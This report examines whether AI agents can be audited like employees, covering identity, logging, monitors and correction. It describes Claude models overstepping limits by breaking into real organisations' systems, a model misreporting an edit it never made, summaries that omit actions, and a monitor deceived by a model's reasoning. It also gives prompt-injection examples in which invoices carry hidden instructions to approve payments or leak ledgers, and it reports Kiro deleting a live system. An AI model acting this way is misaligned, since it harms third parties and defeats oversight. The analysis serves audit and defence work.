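Most existing identifiers work only within one product. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that Cowork's telemetry gives every event that follows from a prompt the same "prompt.id". OpenTelemetry is a common format for sending such records to other systems. The telemetry also records whether a person approved each tool action, rejected it, or had already given permission. By default, though, current versions leave out prompt text and tool inputs, so a company could know that the agent called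 a tool at 09:12 without knowing which row it asked to change.

GitHub's audit log includes the session identifier but, as Cantina's *Can your security platform show who the agent was acting on behalf* points out, leaves out prompts that a developer sends to Copilot from their own machine. Some customers can stream Copilot's requests and responses separately, in a preview. GitHub's listed fields for those records include the user and a request identifier but no session identifier, so even within GitHub, matching a prompt to an action may again depend on the user and the time.

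Cantina, a security company, says the audit trail also tends to break in other places, such as at a shared service account or when an identifier changes as the work moves to another tool. It suggests that buyers ask a vendor to trace one session beyond the first system. That seems a better test than checking a dashboard of agent activity, since a vendor can fill a dashboard with data from its own product alone.

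Matching requests to users by network address works badly for agents, though investigators often use it for people. Priya's laptop has one address and an agent in the cloud has another, so a request she started can look as if it came from a stranger.

### Evidence from outside the model

Asking an agent what it did is the easiest way to find out, but its answer can leave out actions the auditor needs to know about. Priya's agent ends each run with a summary, which is probably right most of the time. However, the white text in the supplier's statement could contain instructions to approve an invoice and leave it out of the summary. If the model followed both instructions, the summary would not show the auditor that the invoice had been approved.

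Silverlock's Agent Activity Log therefore takes its evidence from the components that allow or refuse an action. The identity broker, the harness, the network controls and the software that decides on permissions all write to it. The model's own reports can supplement these entries but never replace them. For the attempted approval, the harness might write:

```
run         7f3c
template    monthly-reconciliation
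principal   priya
actor       reconciliation-agent-4821
component   harness
operation   approve payment
resource    invoice 5520
result      denied
```

The payment system has no entry for this attempt because the request never reached it, so only the harness could have recorded the attempt. The harness's entry separates what the agent requested from the result. Silverlock would add the limits in force at the time, so that an investigator can tell why the harness refused.

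Comparing several sources also helps to expose a bypass. If the network log shows a connection to the payment system at 09:13 and the harness log has no matching call, the agent may have bypassed the harness. The network log alone rarely explains what happened, because encryption usually hides the content of the connection.

A sample transcript in Anthropic's documentation shows why a model's account of its actions can't be relied on. A user asks Claude to fix a failing test. Claude reads the test file and replies that it has updated the test, but the transcript contains no call that edits anything. Anthropic presumably shortened the sample, but an investigator who found the same sequence in a real transcript couldn't conclude that the file had changed. Anthropic cautions that transcripts of local sessions show what Claude received and returned, not what happened on the computer. They can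 also include earlier replies, marked as unverified, that the user's software supplied and that Anthropic couldn't match to anything the model produced.

Records from enforcement points can also be incomplete. The harness can record only the calls that go through it, and if logging fails, the gap looks like inactivity. Anthropic describes Claude Tag's export of network events as best effort, so a missing entry doesn't prove that Claude made no request. Anthropic advises customers to check the connected service's log as well.

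More detailed logs also create privacy and legal risks. Logs of prompts and files contain information about customers and colleagues, and Silverlock thinks a log can be useful without most of it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if the log shows Copilot opened a file, even briefly, the other side in a lawsuit may demand that file.

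### The Copilot entries that went missing

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was testing a product that used Microsoft 365's audit log when he noticed that some entries were incomplete. Normally, when someone asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log recorded which file Copilot had opened. If the person also asked Copilot not to link to the file, the log didn't record it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how an employee about to leave and start a competing company could have used this to read files without the log recording them. The omission could also happen by accident, which is how Korman found it.

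Korman reported the problem at once. Microsoft rated it "important" and told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August. The company decided not to assign a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track flaws, because customers didn't need to install anything. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to tell customers about the problem either. After Korman published his account, he learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier.

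The fix seems to have worked. On 22 August, Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and the log named the files Copilot had used. This was a single test by one website, but it repeated the request that had caused the problem.

Microsoft's reasoning about the CVE number makes sense for a flaw that a company only needs to patch, but organisations continue to rely on old logs after a logging flaw is fixed. Korman warned that any organisation that had used Copilot before 18 August might have an incomplete log. A hospital checking who had opened a patient's file in June 2025 would need to know that the lack of an entry for an employee was only weak evidence that the employee had not opened it.

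The pattern suggests that the log depended partly on what Copilot put in its answer. If so, this is the weakness that Silverlock's rule is meant to avoid. The system that stores the files has to open them before Copilot can read them, and an entry written at that point wouldn't change with the wording of the request.

Microsoft's audit log also missed some changes to the agents themselves. Microsoft's *MC1169075* (2025) announced that the log would start recording administrators' actions on Copilot agents between late October and mid-November 2025. *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (Asböck, 2026) describes a test from the following February, in which the log had entries for blocking an agent and for turning off all third-party agents. It had none for Microsoft's prebuilt agents or for agents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document service, even when Asböck blocked them.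 If the log omits a change made to an agent's permissions in April, an auditor may misjudge what the agent was allowed to do in March.

### Altered and deleted records

An intruder who misuses an agent has a reason to change the log afterwards, and so does an employee who blames the agent for their own mistake. Silverlock's log only accepts additions, but he relies on the storage system to make tampering detectable. OpenAI describes its log files as immutable. That protects OpenAI's copy, but the safety of a downloaded copy depends on where the company stores it.

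Anthropic suggests storing a hash with each exported record, along with the time of the export and the query that produced it. If someone later changes $1,480 to $1,840 in the record, the hash no longer matches. A hash for each record doesn't reveal that a whole record is missing, so Anthropic also recommends noting how many records each export contained. A company could go further and include the previous hash in each new one:

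```
h1 = H(record 1)
h2 = H(h1, record 2)
h3 = H(h2, record 3)
```

Anyone who changes or removes record 1 has to recalculate every later hash. An intruder who controls the whole archive can do that, so the company needs to keep the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't reach. The protection is weak if the agent's own account can write to the archive.

When someone deletes a Slack channel, Anthropic deletes the channel's Claude Tag transcripts but doesn't record the deletion in its audit log. Slack may have its own record, but an investigator would have to know to look there. Removing the channel through Claude's settings does leave an entry in Anthropic's log. A retention setting can delete sessions after a period of inactivity of at least 30 days, and the log has no entries for the individual sessions it deletes.

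The Compliance API can't delete Claude Tag transcripts. It logs each request to read its data, so a company can check who has read the records. A company that wants to keep the transcripts has to export them before anyone removes the channel. For a monthly reconciliation, exporting them after every run would be safer than waiting for the audit.

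## Can an agent be audited as an employee is?

An auditor with good logs can establish that Priya's agent changed the supplier's balance from $1,840 to $1,480 on 1 May. The auditor may not be able to tell from the logs alone why it did so, or whether it will make the same kind of change next month. If Priya had typed the new figure herself, the auditor could ask her both questions.

The claim that a company can audit an agent as it audits an employee depends on five premises:

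1. The auditor can tie each action to whoever took it.
2. The record is complete, and whoever acted didn't write it.
3. A reviewer can find out the reason for an action.
4. Reviewers can keep up with the number of actions.
5. Finding a fault changes what happens next time.

Employees don't meet these conditions perfectly either. They share passwords, agree to discounts over the phone and give false reasons for what they did. To be audited as an employee is, an agent only has to meet the conditions about as well as employees do.

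The first premise holds if the log stores both the person and the agent, as it can under delegation, but fails if several agents share one key. Even a correct name identifies an agent less precisely than it identifies a person. OpenAI treats an agent's identity as a combination of the software behind it, the running copy, the task and often the client and session. If the company switched to another model in April and kept the name "reconciliation-agent", a search for that name will return the work of two different systems.

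The second premise can hold better for an agent than for an employee. If every tool call has to pass through the harness, the harness can log each call itself, while probably nothing records what Priya tells a supplier on the phone. Vendors do get this wrong, as Copilot's missing entries show, but engineers can fix such faults. A company that configures its systems carefully can therefore meet the first two conditions, though the other three are harder to meet.

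### Asking an agent for its reasons

Priya remembers the morning in question. Her explanation might be false, but the auditor can compare it with her emails and her colleagues' memories.

An auditor investigating an agent has the transcript, which sometimes includes the reasoning the model wrote between actions. The auditor can also load the transcript up to the moment of the change, add a question and have the model answer it. This differs from interviewing an employee, because when the model answers in June, its only information about the May run is the transcript. Its answer may be no better than the guess of a colleague who has read all of Priya's emails.

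A third method, which has no equivalent for people, is to change one detail in the transcript and run the agent again. Suppose the agent's stated reason for changing the row was that the supplier's statement gave the balance as $1,480. The auditor edits the statement to match the ledger's $1,840, then runs both versions 100 times against a copy of the ledger. If the agent changes the row in 96 runs with the original statement and in 2 with the edited one, the change depended on the statement's figure. If it does so in 96 and 94 runs, the stated reason had little to do with the change.

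This test is possible only if the company kept the full prompt and every tool result, and the provider still offers the same version of the model. It also requires a realistic copy of the ledger, to avoid making 100 more changes to the real one.

### Anthropic's investigation of its models' break-ins

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Its main investigation used all three methods and covers the first three incidents it disclosed. It has made only a preliminary assessment of the fourth. In each test, the model had to get into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable.

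Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic revised this view and wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

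The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, whose task was to hack a fictional company. The model read that someone at the company regularly installed a software package that nobody had registered on PyPI, Python's public package repository. It registered the name and published malicious code under it. Fifteen outside systems, apparently all security firms' scanners, installed the package. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that security firm's live database.

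Anthropic first tested whether the model could recognise evidence that the system was real. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the run itself, the model clearly recognised about 1% as such signs. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

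The next experiment tested whether the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation was driving its behaviour. Anthropic edited the transcript just before the model committed to publishing the package and resumed the run from there. When the edits gave stronger signs that the system was real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it then acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. That share would be expected to fall sharply if the stated belief explained the behaviour.

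The belief did have some effect, though. When Anthropic inserted a line into the transcript saying explicitly that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. However, edited transcripts can produce unusual behaviour, and these reruns started when the model was already well outside its task.

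The model's answers varied with when and how it was asked. Shortly after it committed to the plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible effect on the real world. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't read.

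Anthropic also asked the model why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted. The model withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less. Employees also retract admissions under questioning, but an employer would hardly rely on such testimony to explain what had happened.

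The reasons given by another model, Claude Opus 4.7, were more accurate. In its reasoning, the model identified the target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target and the model could reach it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so the assumption it stated did affect its actions.

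A single transcript can also misrepresent what an agent usually does. An internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, which looks like good judgement. Anthropic reran the transcript from that point, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

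That model admitted its mistakes more readily. When Anthropic suggested that the model had explained away evidence that the internet was real, it conceded at least some bias in every answer. But the question had already described the bias, so the model may partly have been agreeing with the questioner.

Anthropic also used a tool that turns the models' internal activity into written descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions, but at 44 of them the tool's descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real. The descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. A company that rents a model usually can't make this check.

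Anthropic still trusts the models' reasoning and answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Reruns look more useful to an auditor because they can show that a stated reason is wrong, but they give a probability and can't establish what caused a single logged action.

### Reviewing at machine pace

An agent that makes ten calls a second makes 36,000 in an hour. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each call would need 300 hours to check them all.

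Alarms set for people don't solve this. Suppose the ledger alerts the security team when anyone reads more than 500 entries in an hour. An agent reading ten a second passes that limit after 50 seconds. If a normal monthly reconciliation needs several thousand entries, it will set off the alarm every time until someone raises the limit. The higher limit will miss an employee who copies 600 entries to take to a competitor. The company could set a separate limit for agents if its log distinguishes them from their users.

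Even a well-chosen alarm may come too late. Silverlock points out that an agent with a database connection and a route to the internet can read a table and send it outside before a control designed for people has finished sampling the traffic.

Requiring a person to approve every step would slow the agent down, and Silverlock expects that person to tire and start approving by reflex. Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk", according to Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*. One reason is that the system an attacker is trying to influence is often the one that decides when to call in a person.

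#### Sampling

Auditors of human work usually check a sample. If a share p of an agent's calls is wrong and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is roughly:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Suppose the auditor checks 360 of the 36,000 calls. If the agent misreads dates and gets 1% of its calls wrong, the auditor has about a 97% chance of finding an example. If the agent makes only one bad call, such as approving the invoice in the white text, the chance of finding it is 1%. Sampling therefore works for repeated errors but not for rare ones. A company could check every payment and sample only the calls that read data.

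#### Automated review

Software can read all of an agent's transcripts. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken a person about 77 working years at one minute each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

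That result is encouraging, but the four known cases are a small test of what the search could miss. Anthropic's earlier search, in which an AI agent looked through about 141,000 transcripts, had overlooked a whole set with internet access, including the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed this only while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that tests AI models and is investigating the incidents independently.

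Anthropic also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the original incidents.

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that can block actions | Caught this kind of behaviour reliably |
| Claude Fable 5's filters for hacking | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
| Filters for autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
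| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Missed Mythos 5 and caught the others |

The last monitor missed the worst incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. An auditor can make the same mistake by reading an employee's excuse before looking at the accounts. One remedy would be to review the actions twice, once without the reasoning and once with it, and investigate if either review finds a problem. Leaving out the reasoning altogether would lose evidence such as Opus 4.7's recognition that its target was a real company.

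Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warns about "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model monitors the work of another. Business Today's *Satya Nadella flags 'black box' AI risks* reports that he recommends using different models to check important results, but still wants independent controls outside the models. Computer Weekly's *Exabeam* reports that Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam doubted in 2025 that using AI to police AI agents was practical. Anthropic's search suggests that such monitoring is practical at a very large scale, although its reliability depends on what the monitor is given to read.

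#### Limits before the act

A company can also reduce the number of actions an auditor has to judge. If the payment tool accepts only approved invoices, the auditor can test that rule directly and then concentrate on how employees approve invoices. Anthropic thinks none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, so a working network barrier would have done more than any later review of the transcripts.

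OpenAI suggests that companies decide where to direct human attention by identifying the most serious result an agent can produce before someone or something else makes an independent decision. For Priya's reconciliation, that might be a wrong balance in the ledger or a summary that discloses bank details. A person could review each proposed correction in a few minutes if the approval screen shows the supplier and both figures rather than just a request to "use the ledger".

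Because of these limits, the fourth premise is only partly true. People can't review an agent's work as they would a colleague's, but they can review the few most important actions if software reviews the rest.

### Correcting an agent

Suppose the auditor finds that the ledger was right and the typing error was in the supplier's statement. If Priya had made the change, her manager could explain the mistake and check her next few reconciliations. She would probably remember it and take more care with similar documents, such as credit notes.

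Correcting the agent in a chat may have no lasting effect, because the correction disappears when the run ends unless the harness saves it to the agent's memory. The company has to change something that the next run will use, such as the prompt, the agent's permissions or the model.

#### Changing the prompt

A new instruction is easy to add, and every later run receives it. The company could tell the agent not to change a balance unless a second document supports the new figure, but the agent may not follow that instruction.

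In experiments on Mythos 5, Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the prompt, 55% when one of the model's own turns came after it, and 40% when three did. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity gave it a kind of momentum. These runs had already gone badly wrong, so an instruction given at the start of an ordinary reconciliation may work better, but a company should test the instruction both early and late in a long run.

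Letting an agent give up can work better than forbidding an action. The internal research model began looking for other targets after its assigned machine shut down. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end an impossible task without penalty, the model gave up within four turns in every rerun from that point. In reruns from a later point, after the model had started to debate whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

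The fourth incident started similarly. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target and tried eight times to leave the task before it attacked someone else's machine. An employee in that position could have told a manager the job was impossible. Priya's agent should likewise be able to return an unfinished reconciliation with a list of the rows it couldn't explain.

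#### Changing a permission

If the company removes the agent's "ledger.write" permission, the agent can't repeat the mistake, whatever caused it. This is the most dependable correction, but it also stops the agent from fixing genuine errors. It doesn't improve the agent's judgement, so the agent may still report the wrong balance in its summary.

Silverlock proposes basing such changes on evidence. His Grant Review Loop compares each task template with what its runs did. It recommends removing a permission that many successful runs haven't used, and can recommend adding one if legitimate work keeps failing without it. A person decides whether to make the change, which applies only to later tasks. He warns that an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine, and that a permission that seems useless may be there for a rare emergency.

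#### Changing the model

A newer model can behave much better, though the improvement is harder to measure. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for real systems.

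Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but adding more alignment training reduced the problem on a separate test. So a developer can improve a model's behaviour without fully understanding the original fault, just as a manager can correct a careless employee without learning why they were careless. The manager can usually expect the employee's other habits to stay the same, but a new model may handle supplier statements better and do worse at something nobody thought to check.

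#### Whether the corrected agent is the same actor

An employee is still the same person after a warning, with the same memories, and her record still helps her manager predict what she will do. But a company can replace the model behind an agent while keeping the agent's name, account and permissions. Ten copies may also be running at once under that name, none with any record of what the others are doing.

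Whether the corrected agent counts as the same actor depends on the auditor's purpose. An auditor tracing every change to the ledger needs one continuous history, so the company should keep the agent's name and record each change to its model, prompt and tools. To predict next month's behaviour, the auditor should treat a new model as a new actor, because the old model's good record may not carry over. OpenAI advises a new security review whenever an agent's access or operating environment changes meaningfully.

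The company can test the new version on the old mistake, which it can't easily do with a person. It could run the May reconciliation 100 times and count how often the agent makes the wrong change. If that never happens, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, since an agent that fails 3% of the time would pass all 100 runs about one time in 20. At that rate, a company that runs 1,000 similar tasks a month could get about 30 wrong changes a month.

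Passing this test is also little evidence that an agent will avoid different mistakes. Anthropic did not anticipate the four incidents in its pre-release testing because no test had combined mixed signs of whether the environment was real or simulated with a task that had no permitted solution. Its tests now cover that case, but Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

The fifth premise therefore holds differently for agents. Correcting a shared prompt or permission affects every future run at once, which no manager can do for a whole department. But the company has to make and test the correction itself, because it can't rely on the agent to learn from being caught.

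### Insiders, employees and instrumented software

Microsoft compares agents to insiders, people who can do harm because they have legitimate access. Nadella made the comparison in an essay on 10 October 2026. Nine days later, Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, called agents "agentic insiders". Business Today's *'AI models cannot be trusted'* quotes her as arguing that models aren't inherently malicious, but that training them to get results often leads to reward hacking, where they satisfy the measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. She adds that agents are unpredictable, often have too much access and may collude with other agents even if nobody has hacked them.

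Comparing an agent to an employee is useful because a valid sign-in doesn't by itself make an employee's actions acceptable. Familiar methods of auditing employees, such as looking for behaviour that doesn't fit their usual work, may also work for agents. *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*, in The Indian Express, reports that Microsoft intends its Guardian Agents to do this by watching every action of other agents around the clock.

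*'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Nadella wants every meaningful action to leave tamper-resistant evidence that people can read without relying on the model's own account. He also wants an audit process that the model can't control. Microsoft doesn't propose to question an agent as an employer would question a suspected insider. Nadella does call for access to models' reasoning, but cautions that it doesn't yet reliably reflect how they reach decisions. Anthropic's investigation supports this caution, because a monitor that relied on Mythos 5's own reasoning missed the worst incident. Gallot wants security tools to check why an agent is acting and whether this fits the task.

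OpenAI puts more weight on how agents differ from employees. For its invoice task, it would govern an employee through an approval policy for their role, conventional software through fixed validation rules, and an agent through limits on the task and a separate approval step. An auditor would therefore examine the employee's decisions and test the software's rules. For the agent, the auditor would have to do some of both and also check that the approval step works.

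OpenAI therefore advises companies not to treat agent identities as workforce identities, even when an agent is closely tied to its user. If Priya's company registered the agent as another finance analyst, the company might give it all of an analyst's permissions and review them once a quarter. The agent could finish thousands of tasks between reviews. Microsoft's products also give agents identities separate from their users', so the two companies disagree less than one might expect from the word "insider".

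Agents may also be easier to audit than people. Silverlock describes them as instrumented software, meaning that the programs around them can record what they do. An auditor can keep every tool call, put the same question to 1,000 copies and change one fact to see what difference it makes. The auditor can sometimes also read the model's reasoning, though this is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. An employer can't repeat a situation exactly with an employee or read her thoughts.

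This case is convincing about what an agent did and how often it would do it again, but much weaker about why. Anthropic had its models' full reasoning, access to their internal activity and their training records, and still couldn't determine whether Mythos 5's stated belief was genuine. Priya's auditor would probably have a transcript without the reasoning and, if the provider still offered the model in June, a chance to run it again.

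## Who answers for an action done in a user's name

Priya's company may have to decide who is responsible for a mistake before anyone can explain why the agent made it. Suppose an invoice contains hidden instructions for any AI system to send the full ledger to an outside address. Priya's agent reads the invoice during the reconciliation and follows them, sending every supplier's bank details to an outsider. The agent had permission to send mail, and nobody had limited the recipients. The mail system's log lists Priya as the sender.

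An auditor could take her name to mean that she sent the message, that she authorised it, or that she must answer for it.

The model chose the recipient and the harness made the call, while Priya may have been at lunch, so she didn't send it in any ordinary sense. If the log also named the agent, readers wouldn't conclude that she had sent it herself.

Whether Priya authorised the email depends on what counts as authorisation. The agent had a valid token that let it send mail for her, which is all the mail system checks. But she had asked for a summary for her team, which nobody would take as permission to send the whole ledger to a stranger. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, an overview from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, warns that agents may exceed a user's "actual or intended" authority. Priya's agent stayed within its permissions but went well beyond what she intended.

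The log can't show whether Priya must answer for the email, because that depends on her duties. If she had seen the outside address on an approval screen and clicked yes, her manager could fairly ask her why. If the screen had shown only "Send email?", her click would be a weaker reason to hold her responsible. The same is true of a click made by reflex, which the US standards agency NIST warns in *Back to the Future* undermines the accountability that approval was meant to provide. Priya might also have to answer for an action she neither took nor authorised, for example if she left the agent running after a colleague warned her about the invoice.

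### The AWS outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, failed after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, and Amazon published a rebuttal.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Kiro, the coding tool, chose to "delete and recreate the environment" as the best solution, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineers who used them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

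Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, its tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default.

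The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false" and later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the deletion, whether a person or an agent attempted it. But this doesn't explain why Kiro deleted a working system, and Kiro's default setting doesn't show whether it requested approval first.

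"User error" is also a strange description of a role with more permissions than expected, since someone other than the engineer who used the role may have configured it. Kiro carried out the deletion and an engineer had let it make changes, but neither fact shows who should have noticed that the role was too broad. Amazon itself responded by changing its process, including by making peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which customers rely on.

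The company may also share the responsibility, because an employer that pushes its staff to use an agent has a weaker case for blaming them when the agent fails. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leadership had set a target of 80% weekly use for Kiro and tracked its adoption closely.

A similar argument followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Internal documents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents, according to press reports cited by Fortune (2026). Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A log that named only the engineer would correctly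 record who acted but omit the tool's part in the mistake.

### May the person who asked approve the result?

Peer review extends separation of duties from payments to other sensitive work. It protects against mistakes, because a second person may notice them, and against fraud, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. Software teams apply it to pull requests, which are proposed code changes. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, advises teams to stop people from approving their own pull requests.

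Giving an agent its own identity makes the log clearer, but it can let a developer get around a rule that someone other than the author must approve each change. Suppose a developer asks an agent to write a change and then approves it. If the agent and the developer count as separate principals, the change satisfies the rule even though only one person was involved. Counting them as one principal would mean that the developer had approved their own work.

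GitHub prevents this with a rule for its coding agent. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that if a repository requires approvals, a user's approval of a Copilot pull request doesn't count towards the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it. An earlier version of the documentation applied the rule specifically to the person who had asked Copilot for the change.

GitHub combines Copilot and the user when it counts approvals, but treats them as separate when deciding whether to run automated workflows. By default, when Copilot submits code, the workflows that test or deploy it don't run until a person approves them, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares Copilot to an outside contributor to an open-source project, so GitHub doesn't extend its trust in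 the developer to the agent. Combining the two for approvals and separating them for workflows are both the more cautious choices, though administrators can now let the workflows run without approval.

GitLab gets a similar result through whom it records as author and committer. According to GitLab's *Composite Identity*, the person who made the request is always the author of the merge request, GitLab's term for a pull request, even when the agent's service account created it. By default, authors can't approve their own merge requests, so the person can't approve the agent's work. When the agent pushes changes directly through Git, the version-control software, GitLab lists the agent as the author and the person as the committer. An optional setting also stops committers from approving.

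| Arrangement | Recorded author | Can the requester supply the required approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent as an ordinary separate user | The agent | Yes |
| GitHub's rule for Copilot | Copilot | No |
| GitLab, when a person starts the work | The person | No |
| GitLab, when an automatic trigger starts the work | The agent's service account | No requester to exclude |

The last row leaves a gap when a developer sets up a trigger that has an agent write code every night. No person requests the individual changes, and GitLab lists the service account as both author and committer, so the developer could presumably approve the agent's code.

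A company could close the gap by comparing the people behind each step rather than the accounts. Let h(x) be the set of people who set x to work, including anyone who wrote its trigger, and let h(x) contain only x when x is a person. An approval would count only if:

```
h(author) ∩ h(approver) = {}
```

If Priya had one agent prepare a payment and another approve it, both sets would be {Priya} and the approval wouldn't count. If Daniel's agent approved it instead, the sets would differ and the payment would pass the rule, even though nobody may have looked at it. So the company would also need to require that a person other than Priya examine the payment.

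A developer who asked an agent to write code may spot errors in it more easily than its author would, which is some reason to let the developer approve it. But the developer also chose the task and its wording, wants the work finished, and could have told the agent to include something improper. Letting the developer review the code without counting that review as the required approval keeps the benefit and avoids most of the risk.

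GitHub has since let administrators count Copilot's approval towards the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, September 2026). The setting is off by default, and repository administrators can limit it to certain files. If a repository requires one approval and an administrator turns the setting on for all files, a developer could write a change and merge it without another person reading it. An AI reviewer may still catch mistakes, but it is a much weaker protection against fraud than a human one, because the developer may be able to mislead it with text in the code.

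### What the rules require

Several existing rules require organisations to identify users or keep attributable records. Most predate agents and do not specify how to record an action that an agent takes for someone.

The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires organisations such as hospitals to give each user a unique name or number to track their identity. This is a good reason not to let an agent work under a nurse's ordinary login. But the rule doesn't settle whether an agent that opens a patient's file for the nurse is itself a user, or whether the hospital should record the agent or the nurse as having opened it.

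PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires a unique ID for each user. It allows shared accounts only as an exception, and only if the company can trace each action to an individual. That is a reason to record which user started an agent, but it doesn't establish that the user did what the agent did.

The standard's rule on code review is harder to apply to agents. A version quoted by GitLab requires review by "individuals other than the originating code author". Taken literally, this would let a developer review code they had asked an agent to write, because the agent wrote it. To prevent this, the company would need a stricter rule of its own, such as GitHub's.

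In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records that companies keep under Food and Drug Administration rules. It requires time-stamped audit trails of operators' entries and actions, and each electronic signature must belong to only one person. Companies must also have written policies that hold people responsible for actions initiated under their signatures. This last requirement comes closest to settling who answers for an agent's act. If a scientist lets an agent sign a laboratory record with her signature, she would be responsible under that policy. But the regulation doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent changes a record without signing it.

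The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and to let people intervene or stop the system. According to Okta, which sells identity software, the postponed requirements take effect on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Okta argues that the audit trail must prove which person granted the agent's authority. Such proof would be useful evidence, but it goes further than a duty to record events. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds the authority someone gave it. An ordinary supplier reconciliation like Priya's probably isn't high-risk.

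FINRA has left US brokerage firms' existing duties in place. Ruppert notes that complicated chains of reasoning can make an agent's results hard to trace, but his overview creates no new requirements. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and where to involve people, but it doesn't prescribe a format for the record. According to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, wants firms to have people accountable for AI processes and expects this to become more important with agents. A firm therefore remains responsible when it uses an agent, but these statements don't settle which employee should be named as responsible for a trade.

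NIST has taken up the question more directly but has no answer yet. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how organisations could tie an agent's actions to a person's authorization and ensure non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can credibly deny an action later. They proposed a project to link users to their agents for accountability and each action to the agent that performed it. The project would start with agents inside companies and exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

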